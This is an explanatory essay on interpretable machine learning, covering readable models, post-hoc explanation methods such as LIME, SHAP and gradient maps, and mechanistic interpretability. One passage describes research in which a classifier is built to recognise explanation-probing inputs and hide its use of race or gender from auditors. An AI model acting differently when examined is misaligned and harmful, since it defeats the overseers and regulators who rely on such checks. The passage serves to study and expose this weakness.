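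Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is simple enough to state in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. She reports that it produces false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, although CORELS finished this one in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed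 to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

COMPAS is an imperfect example for a dispute about deep learning. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its maker published it, so the comparison is mostly an argument against secrecy. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. FICO, the company that ran it, told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well, and an additive model from Rudin's group won a prize.

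She proposed that for certain serious decisions the law should forbid a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only make sellers report how well readable models do on the same task. Both proposals would allow Hinton's surgeon, a system with a 90% cure rate, if no readable model could match it. Unlike his view, they would require the seller to look for a readable model first.

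### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin's proposals would matter little if readable models rarely performed as well as opaque ones. She expects that they often do, and her reasoning starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small distance of the lowest.

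Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform about equally well, to noise. If two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, no model can get both right, and many models will get about the same share of patients right. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and includes a complicated curve, it also includes the curves that stay close to that one, some of which may be smoother and simpler. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes this more precise. If every complicated model has a simple one within a certain distance, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate neighbourhoods of that size that fit inside it.

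The result depends on that condition, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) likewise relies on stated assumptions to prove that simpler models exist. A simpler model may also still be hard to read. A polynomial with eight terms is simpler than one with ten, but few people could follow either. The argument gives researchers a good reason to look for a readable model on noisy data, but they have to search to find out whether one exists.

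In Rudin's experience, the search for a readable model could improve accuracy. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could understand the regression, they pointed out problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. Benchmarks cannot measure this benefit because they test every method on the same fixed data.

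### What readability costs on tables of data

Benchmarks show how often a readable model loses when the data stay fixed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 tables of real data and rated them on the scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. After tuning, the explainable boosting machine, a modern version of Caruana's additive model, scored 1292. LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 1532, a neural network called RealMLP scored 1569, and linear models scored 919. By these ratings, the additive model would beat LightGBM on about one table in five and a linear model on about nine in ten.

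Ratings of this kind count wins without measuring their size, and the margins can be tiny. On the 24 real datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the average area under the curve was 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9080 for the explainable boosting machine. This additive model ranked ahead of XGBoost, another widely used tree-based method, on the regression datasets in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026). A newer readable model did worse, matching or beating XGBoost on three real datasets and losing on eleven, according to *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026).

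Black-box models have meanwhile improved. The most accurate on tabular data are now tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance that can predict from a new table without further tuning. Ratings in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of these models, imply that the best foundation model would beat the best linear model on about 93% of 98 classification datasets. The same linear model performed roughly as well as random forests, so complexity alone does not guarantee better predictions.

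A small loss of accuracy matters more to some users than to others. Dmitry Malioutov of IBM told Nautilus that he once offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules. Every percentage point of accuracy mattered to the company, but it chose the rules because its staff could relate to them.

A harder problem for Rudin's position is that the interpretable models closest to black boxes in accuracy are often difficult to read. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card. The explainable boosting machine that nearly tied with LightGBM had an average complexity of 2,278 on the paper's measure. The two more compact models that the paper introduces scored between 0.6 and 1.4 points (out of 100) lower than the leaders across all 40 datasets. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms in such machines have contours too irregular for practitioners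 to interpret meaningfully or compare with what experts know. He replaces each term with a single smooth hump. On six datasets, his models were about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms and slightly less accurate than those with them.

Caruana and colleagues faced the problem of size themselves. Their second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. They suggested sorting the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk, and found that usually fewer than 100 were relevant. Sorting is a reasonable way to explain one prediction, but nobody could check the whole model for another asthma rule by reading only the top terms for each patient.

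According to Nautilus, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in a 2015 blog post that one purpose of machine learning is to build models that use more features than any person could consciously account for, and that researchers could "place faith in empirical success" instead. His point also applies to simple methods. In a linear model with 5,000 inputs, a reader can look up any weight but cannot keep the others in mind while judging whether that weight makes sense.

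### Images and language

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the low noise in these problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two similar patients may have different outcomes. With less noise, fewer models tie for best, so there is less reason to expect a simple one among them.

The inputs are also harder to use. A doctor can make sense of a rule about age, but a rule about the brightness of one pixel is meaningless because a chair may be anywhere in the picture. Similarly, the effect of a word depends on the words around it. No rule list or additive model comes close to a large language model at answering arbitrary questions or writing an essay, and even networks deliberately trained to be sparse are far too large to fit on an index card.

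For images, Rudin proposes building part of the explanation into the network. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, did this by adding a prototype layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, the layer selects patches of training photographs as typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. It chooses the class with the highest total. A user can see the matching patches, and their similarities determine the output.

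Rudin reported that the prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. That is a considerable achievement, but the evidence comes from the group that developed the prototype networks, and recognising bird species is a much narrower task than those current vision systems handle.

The explanation is also less complete than a short list of rules. People can read the final sum, but an ordinary deep network still turns the photograph into the numbers that the prototype layer compares. Rudin criticises heat maps for showing which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it, and her critics could make a similar objection to prototypes. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched the throat in the photograph to the one in the prototype, but not whether the match depended on colour, feather texture or light.

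## The view that a decision can be explained after the fact

A bank or hospital with an accurate network may not want to give it up for a readable model, and it may have no readable model for photographs. Post-hoc methods let it keep the network and explain its decisions afterwards. The best-known are feature attributions, which score each part of the input. LIME fits a simple model around one decision, Shapley values divide the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory, and gradient maps measure how quickly the output changes with each pixel.

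### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME works on any kind of model because it only has to run the model on new inputs and record the outputs, without access to the weights. The idea is that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may be close to a straight line around one input, much as a winding road looks straight for a few metres.

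Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a wolf. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "wolf". It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. To keep the explanation short, it lets only a fixed number of patches (ten, say) have nonzero weights. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation.

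If f is the network and g is the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy kept, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

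To test whether these explanations help people find a fault in a classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Before seeing the explanations, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

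The change is large, but the students were looking at the same photographs for a second time, and nearly half had already suspected snow. The fault was also unusually simple. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Julius Adebayo and coauthors later found that explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a misleading pattern of this sort.

The way LIME removes a patch can also distort the result. If it fills the gap with the patch's average colour, a patch of snow becomes off-white and still looks like snow. *LIMEtree* (2020) argues that this swap may have little effect on a network's output, and that explanations change with the fill colour. The first point casts doubt on LIME's finding about the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues had other evidence that their classifier used snow, because they had chosen the training photographs for that purpose, but someone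 explaining an unfamiliar network would not have such evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no selection of patches can explain that, since the tint is not in any particular part of the image.

They also tried LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that judged each product review by at most ten of its words, so they knew which words the models had used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the husky experiment, although people can understand models that simple without LIME.

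### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide what a team earns among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them in an explanation method called SHAP, which treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

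Take two models with two features, A and B:

| Features present | Output of first model | Output of second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A alone | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first model, A adds 0.2 if it joins first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.6 if it joins after B (from 0.2 to 0.8), so its Shapley value is 0.4. B adds 0.1 or 0.5, so its value is 0.3. Together they account for the whole difference of 0.7 between having neither feature and having both. For n features, the value of feature i is

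φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores, plus a starting value for when no feature is known, must add up to the output. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third conditions.

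Two models can have the same Shapley values but respond differently when an input is removed. In the second model, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.3 in either order, so their Shapley values are the same as in the first model. But removing B lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.3 in the first model and to 0.5 in the second. Subtracting B's Shapley value of 0.3 from 0.8 gives the right answer only for the second model.

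Many other models give the same values, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. Any model does so if it has the same outputs as before for neither feature and for both, and its output for A alone is 0.1 higher than for B alone. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, removing B could leave such a model's output anywhere from 0.1 to 1. So removing B could raise the output, even though B's value is positive. The attribution therefore does not determine how the output would change if an input changed.

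Lundberg and Lee's theorem also assumes we know the model's output when a feature is absent. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over possible values of the missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorem does not specify how to define these outputs, and that the choice has consequences.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for patients who smoke and 0 for everyone else, and half of patients smoke. The data also include a column for whether each patient buys cigarettes, which always matches smoking but isn't used by the model. To explain the output of 1 for a smoker, we can average over real patients who share her known features. Knowing that she buys cigarettes is then as informative as knowing that she smokes, so each column gets a value of 0.25. If we instead fill in the missing column as though the two were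 unrelated, smoking gets 0.5 and buying cigarettes gets 0. Both calculations satisfy the theorem. The second better describes what the model uses, but it requires running the model on patients who smoke and never buy cigarettes, and the data contain no such patients.

Shapley values can be calculated exactly only for small models. The 46 features in Caruana's pneumonia data form about 70 trillion combinations, so software samples some of them and fits a weighted linear model. This is much like LIME, but it uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the three conditions. A linear model with unrelated features needs no sampling or fitting, because the Shapley value of each feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, which anyone could work out from the model itself.

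### Gradient maps

The backward pass used in training can also compute how quickly an output, such as the score for "bird", changes with each pixel. These rates make up the gradient, which can be displayed as a heat map, called a saliency map, showing which pixels the output is most sensitive to.

The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

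Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the actual photograph. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by how far the pixel has moved:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i on the straight line from b to x

where x is the photograph and b is the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole output. In general the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The method usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

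The baseline affects what the map can show. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so the map gives that pixel no credit however much the network depends on it. This would be a serious flaw if the image showed a very dark mole.

Two methods can also disagree when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, like a chain that is only as strong as its weaker link. If the links have strengths of 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the weaker link. Shapley values give half to each, because the chain has no strength if either is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. The better answer depends on the purpose. Integrated gradients are more useful for deciding which link to strengthen, and Shapley values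 for deciding whether either link can be removed.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. Such a map might outline the bird in a photograph, which looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird". The researchers replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another starting at the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. This gradually destroys everything the network learned in training, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

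Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark the regions that count towards a class. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change even when all the weights were random. Neither did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation.

In the integrated gradients maps, the shape of the bird remained visible after several layers had been given random weights, so a person comparing the maps by eye might have noticed little difference. But the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, changed almost immediately. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the correlation between the original and later pixel rankings dropped to zero. They found that the picture itself dominates these maps because the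 method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised it. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without a network. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to that output.

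This test can rule a method out, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new kind of image model, found that they changed considerably when the weights were random, and inferred that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because even a thoroughly misleading map would pass if it changed with the weights.

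### A biased model in disguise

LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, which are often unlike anything in the real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest seller could exploit this to get a biased system past a regulator.

Slack and colleagues started with records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County and a classifier that used only race, giving one prediction to every African American defendant and the other to everyone else. They then trained a second model, a random forest, to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would create. The finished system used race when a record looked real and a made-up feature unrelated to race when it looked artificial. They also hid the use of race in a system built on data from 1,994 American communities, and the use of gender in one built on data from 1,000 German loan applicants.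 They report that neither LIME nor SHAP identified race or gender as important for any test case.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on the defendants' records and got almost identical results. They also varied the hidden detector's accuracy, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1. The disguise began to work against SHAP with a mediocre detector, at a score of about 0.5, and became gradually more effective as the detector improved. LIME remained reliable until about 0.75, then failed abruptly. They suggested multiplying the two methods' attributions together, and the combination was harder to fool than either method alone. But they tested it only against detectors designed for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector designed for the combination. They also did not check whether the combination explains models that have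 no disguise well.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, warn that vendors could use misleading explanations to "fairwash" their systems. Some audits would still detect the bias. The system had to treat real defendants according to race, so comparing its predictions for different races would have exposed the bias immediately, as Maya Krishnan's argument against interpretability would suggest.

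An honest developer has no reason to build such a detector, but training still does little to make a network behave sensibly on a half-grey photograph or a patient record that could not exist. If an explanation depends heavily on such inputs, it may describe behaviour that will never occur in use.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that the problem is much more general than the two models with identical Shapley values. Its main theorem covers any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The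 theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, but not LIME or plain gradients.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over a range around the input, and that the baseline includes values outside the part of that range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

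Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and it gives an applicant a score of 0.6 when the average for all applicants is 0.5. By completeness, her income gets an attribution of +0.1. Two models could both produce these numbers even if earning slightly more would raise her score under one and lower it under the other, as long as the second model's scores for people with very different incomes kept its average at 0.5. The attribution would be +0.1 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it which model the lender uses. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

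The theorem applies to any rule a user might choose for guessing from the attribution whether the score would rise or fall. Let p be the probability that the rule is right when the score would rise, and q the probability that it is right when the score would fall, each taken for the model that makes it lowest. Then p + q cannot exceed 1, a total that tossing a coin already achieves.

The theorem also applies when the user asks whether a feature matters at all. For example, the counting network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, so it outputs 0 when both are on. If the baseline is both inputs off, turning on either input first raises the output from 0 to 1, and turning on the other lowers it back to 0. Each input's Shapley value is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, even though switching off either one would change the output.

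Bilodeau and colleagues say that researchers have made the corresponding mistake with real data. A team studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The rule may have had no effect, but the Shapley value alone does not show that.

A guarantee that fails for the least favourable model might still hold for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For each network they picked 20 examples, moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

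SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on plain gradients did much better on some tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence than the others about how people use heat maps, because the features were single pixels. A doctor wants to know whether a network relied on a lesion or on a ruler beside it, and a method might get that right while being wrong about each pixel. But the theorem also covers groups of features, so there is no general guarantee for regions either.

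### Rudin's objection and a defence

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. This objection does not depend on any of these experiments. A user cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong about the decision in front of her. The inventors of the best-known methods accept much of this. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

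The objection is convincing when someone offers a simple model as a substitute for the network. It is weaker against a more modest claim, because an explanation can leave out most of a model without saying anything false about it. For example, "Without B, the output would have been 0.3" is true of the first model in the table above, although nobody could reconstruct the model from it. Even the Shapley value of 0.3 is a true statement about an average, but readers usually want one of the numbers that went into the average, and they cannot work it out from the Shapley value.

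The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Aastrup Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring defend post-hoc methods in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They grant that these methods only approximate a network's reasoning, but argue that the explanations can still be useful. Doctors can gain a functional understanding of a system if, for example, they become better at predicting how its output would change for a patient with different data. Like Hinton, they draw a comparison with human experts. They also quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that idealised models contribute to scientific understanding even though they are literally false.

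The comparison with science is helpful but incomplete. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows that the result will be good for a cannonball and bad for a feather, but a doctor looking at SHAP values has no similar knowledge of when they mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than guessing at predicting how the output would change. The defence can still succeed for a particular method and task, but only if someone has checked that the explanations lead to correct predictions there. Hatherley and his coauthors cite studies in which explanations helped people who worked with AI, including radiologists, though they also acknowledge studies in which explanations made matters worse.

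One of their own examples shows why it matters whether an explanation is faithful. A manager rejects a proposal for new equipment and blames a lack of money, but her real reason is that she worries how the change would affect her role. The lack of money is real and would justify the decision, but if her colleagues found the money, she would still say no. In the same way, a bank could give a rejected applicant a respectable reason that was not the one its model used, and the applicant could spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

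Some researchers also want more than functional understanding. LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions. By that standard, the network that counts its active inputs and one that compares them directly should get the same explanation, although they compute the answer differently. Finding out which steps a network carries out requires examining its internal workings.

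### Uses that survive the tests

Post-hoc explanations are most useful for raising suspicions that someone can then check. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that sorted posts from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. But their explanation method, LIME, showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

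A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Someone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both to people without expertise in machine learning, who were good at picking the better one. In another experiment, similar volunteers marked words to remove from the original classifier. The researchers retrained it without those words and passed the result to new volunteers, for three rounds in total. Each volunteer spent an average of 3.6 minutes on a round, so a final classifier took three people just under 11 minutes. It did much better on the web pages than the original.

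This use does not require every attribution to be right. If LIME wrongly flags a word, the developers waste a little time removing it and testing again. But an explanation that contains nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a model is sound, as the disguised classifiers and the zero Shapley values in the counting network both show. A regulator should not accept such an explanation from a seller as proof that a system ignores race.

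Attributions that add up can also be used to account for an amount. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from a customer's credit record, where the size of the premium matters and it makes sense to break it down into parts. Shapley values can do this relative to an average customer, as long as the parts aren't treated as advice on how to get a lower premium.

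For advice, it is usually better to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients correctly show whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend repeated runs and calculate how many a user would need. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and she wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can alter the output by more than 1%. By their formula, testing five random values of a single feature gives her a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. For ten features that can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, she would need roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%.

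A related approach, the counterfactual explanation, gives a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income on the same loan application. It answers the applicant's question directly, and she can confirm it by running the model once. Amann and colleagues note that useful examples can be difficult and computationally demanding to find. The search may show that the bank would have approved the loan if she were ten years younger. This is true of the model but doesn't help her, though it might interest a regulator.

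## The view that researchers can read the network's mechanism

A counterfactual can show a loan applicant which change would have reversed the bank's decision, but not the steps the network took from her application to its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those steps. With a copy of the weights, they can record every activation, change any weight or activation, and run the same input again. They expect to find that training has produced an organised calculation.

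### Neurons that detect curves

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the aims of this research in *Zoom In*. They proposed studying individual neurons (another word for units) and the weights between them, much as biologists began to study cells once they had microscopes. Most earlier work had looked for a simple account of a network's whole behaviour. The group had already spent thousands of hours on this closer study, and took their examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

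"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that networks consist of understandable features, each corresponding to a direction in the activations, meaning one neuron or a particular combination of neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that carry out recognisable algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

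One of their examples is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. When a program adjusted an image to make one of these neurons respond strongly, it produced a picture of curves. The photographs that activated the neuron most also contained curves at the expected angle. As the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. The weights fit this account too. The strong positive connections from an earlier, cruder curve detector lie along the shape of the curve, and later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of a new detector by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one.

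The handmade copy is especially good evidence, because someone who misunderstood how the neuron works would be unlikely to build a working replacement. Olah and colleagues concede that the neuron might still respond to something else on rare occasions.

Olah and colleagues' third claim conflicts with Hinton's view that retraining a network produces different features in its middle layers. They report curve detectors in every nontrivial vision network they had examined carefully. But curves are simple features, and these neurons are in an early layer, so Hinton could accept the finding and still be right about more complex features in later layers.

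### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi give the programme a philosophical basis in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that does well on new cases must have learned some structure in its data, and that its computations over that structure already explain its outputs. The researcher's job is to extract this explanation. A proposed explanation can therefore be wrong even if it predicts every output. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. For the network that counts its active inputs, "the inputs match, so the answer is 0" is only behaviourally faithful.

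They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- It is about the model itself, and not the larger system of prompts, tools and written reasoning around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions.
- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output, with no gaps.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

A LIME explanation that a classifier relied on snow fails the third condition because it does not describe what happened between the picture and the answer. A complete printout of the arithmetic would meet all four conditions, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count it as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Showing every number in the small "exclusive or" network had the same problem.

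The second condition raises the question of when a pattern of activations represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a unit in Pomerleau's van-steering network seems to represent roadside grass. If it does, its activation should carry information about whether the picture contains grass. Removing that information should make the steering worse. And copying the activation from a picture with grass into a run on a picture without any should make the network steer as though grass were there. Many units might pass the first test by coincidence, but the other two require the rest of the network to use the signal.

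Researchers have no known true explanation of a network against which to check a proposed one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and still holds when researchers intervene on the network, it would be a miracle if it were badly wrong. The argument depends on accurate predictions, and they acknowledge that some published explanations are less successful layer by layer. It also assumes that no rival explanation would make the same predictions.

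The whole programme also depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory optimism and offer no argument for it. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison of object recognition with Go is a reason to doubt it, at least for some skills. But researchers have met the standard almost completely for one small network.

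### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network used for language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 70 + 60 gives 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

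They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. It does so on five circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first layer converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
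2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The last layer scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), added up over the five frequencies.

For 70 and 60 at frequency 14, the angles are 242.1° and 156.1°. The second step gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The number 17 is also at 38.2° on this circle, so going around the circle replaces the step of subtracting 113 from 130.

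The score cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would beat the closest wrong ones by only a tiny margin. The table gives the scores of three candidates for 70 + 60, counting all five frequencies equally (the real network weights them somewhat differently).

| Frequency | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 |
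|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5.000 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14, the wrong answer, 25, scores almost as high as the right answer, 17. The other frequencies separate the two, because only the right answer scores high at every frequency.

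Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the network's activations and weights, which suggested this account. They then tested it by altering the network's computation and measuring the loss, the error that training reduces, which was about 0.00000024 on the test pairs before any changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

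They also tested the account on the network's middle layer, which has 512 neurons. The account implies that the last layer uses only ten combinations of these neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten cut the loss by half. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, higher than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

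This is far stronger evidence than any heat map offers, because the account covers each stage from input to output and each intervention could have refuted it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an example of an explanation faithful in their stricter sense. It is still approximate, since the five-frequency formula explains 95% of the variance in the output scores, and 79 of the neurons did not fit a single frequency well. It also covers only this network and others like it, because different training settings can produce different algorithms for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes the circles as established and asks how training produces them.

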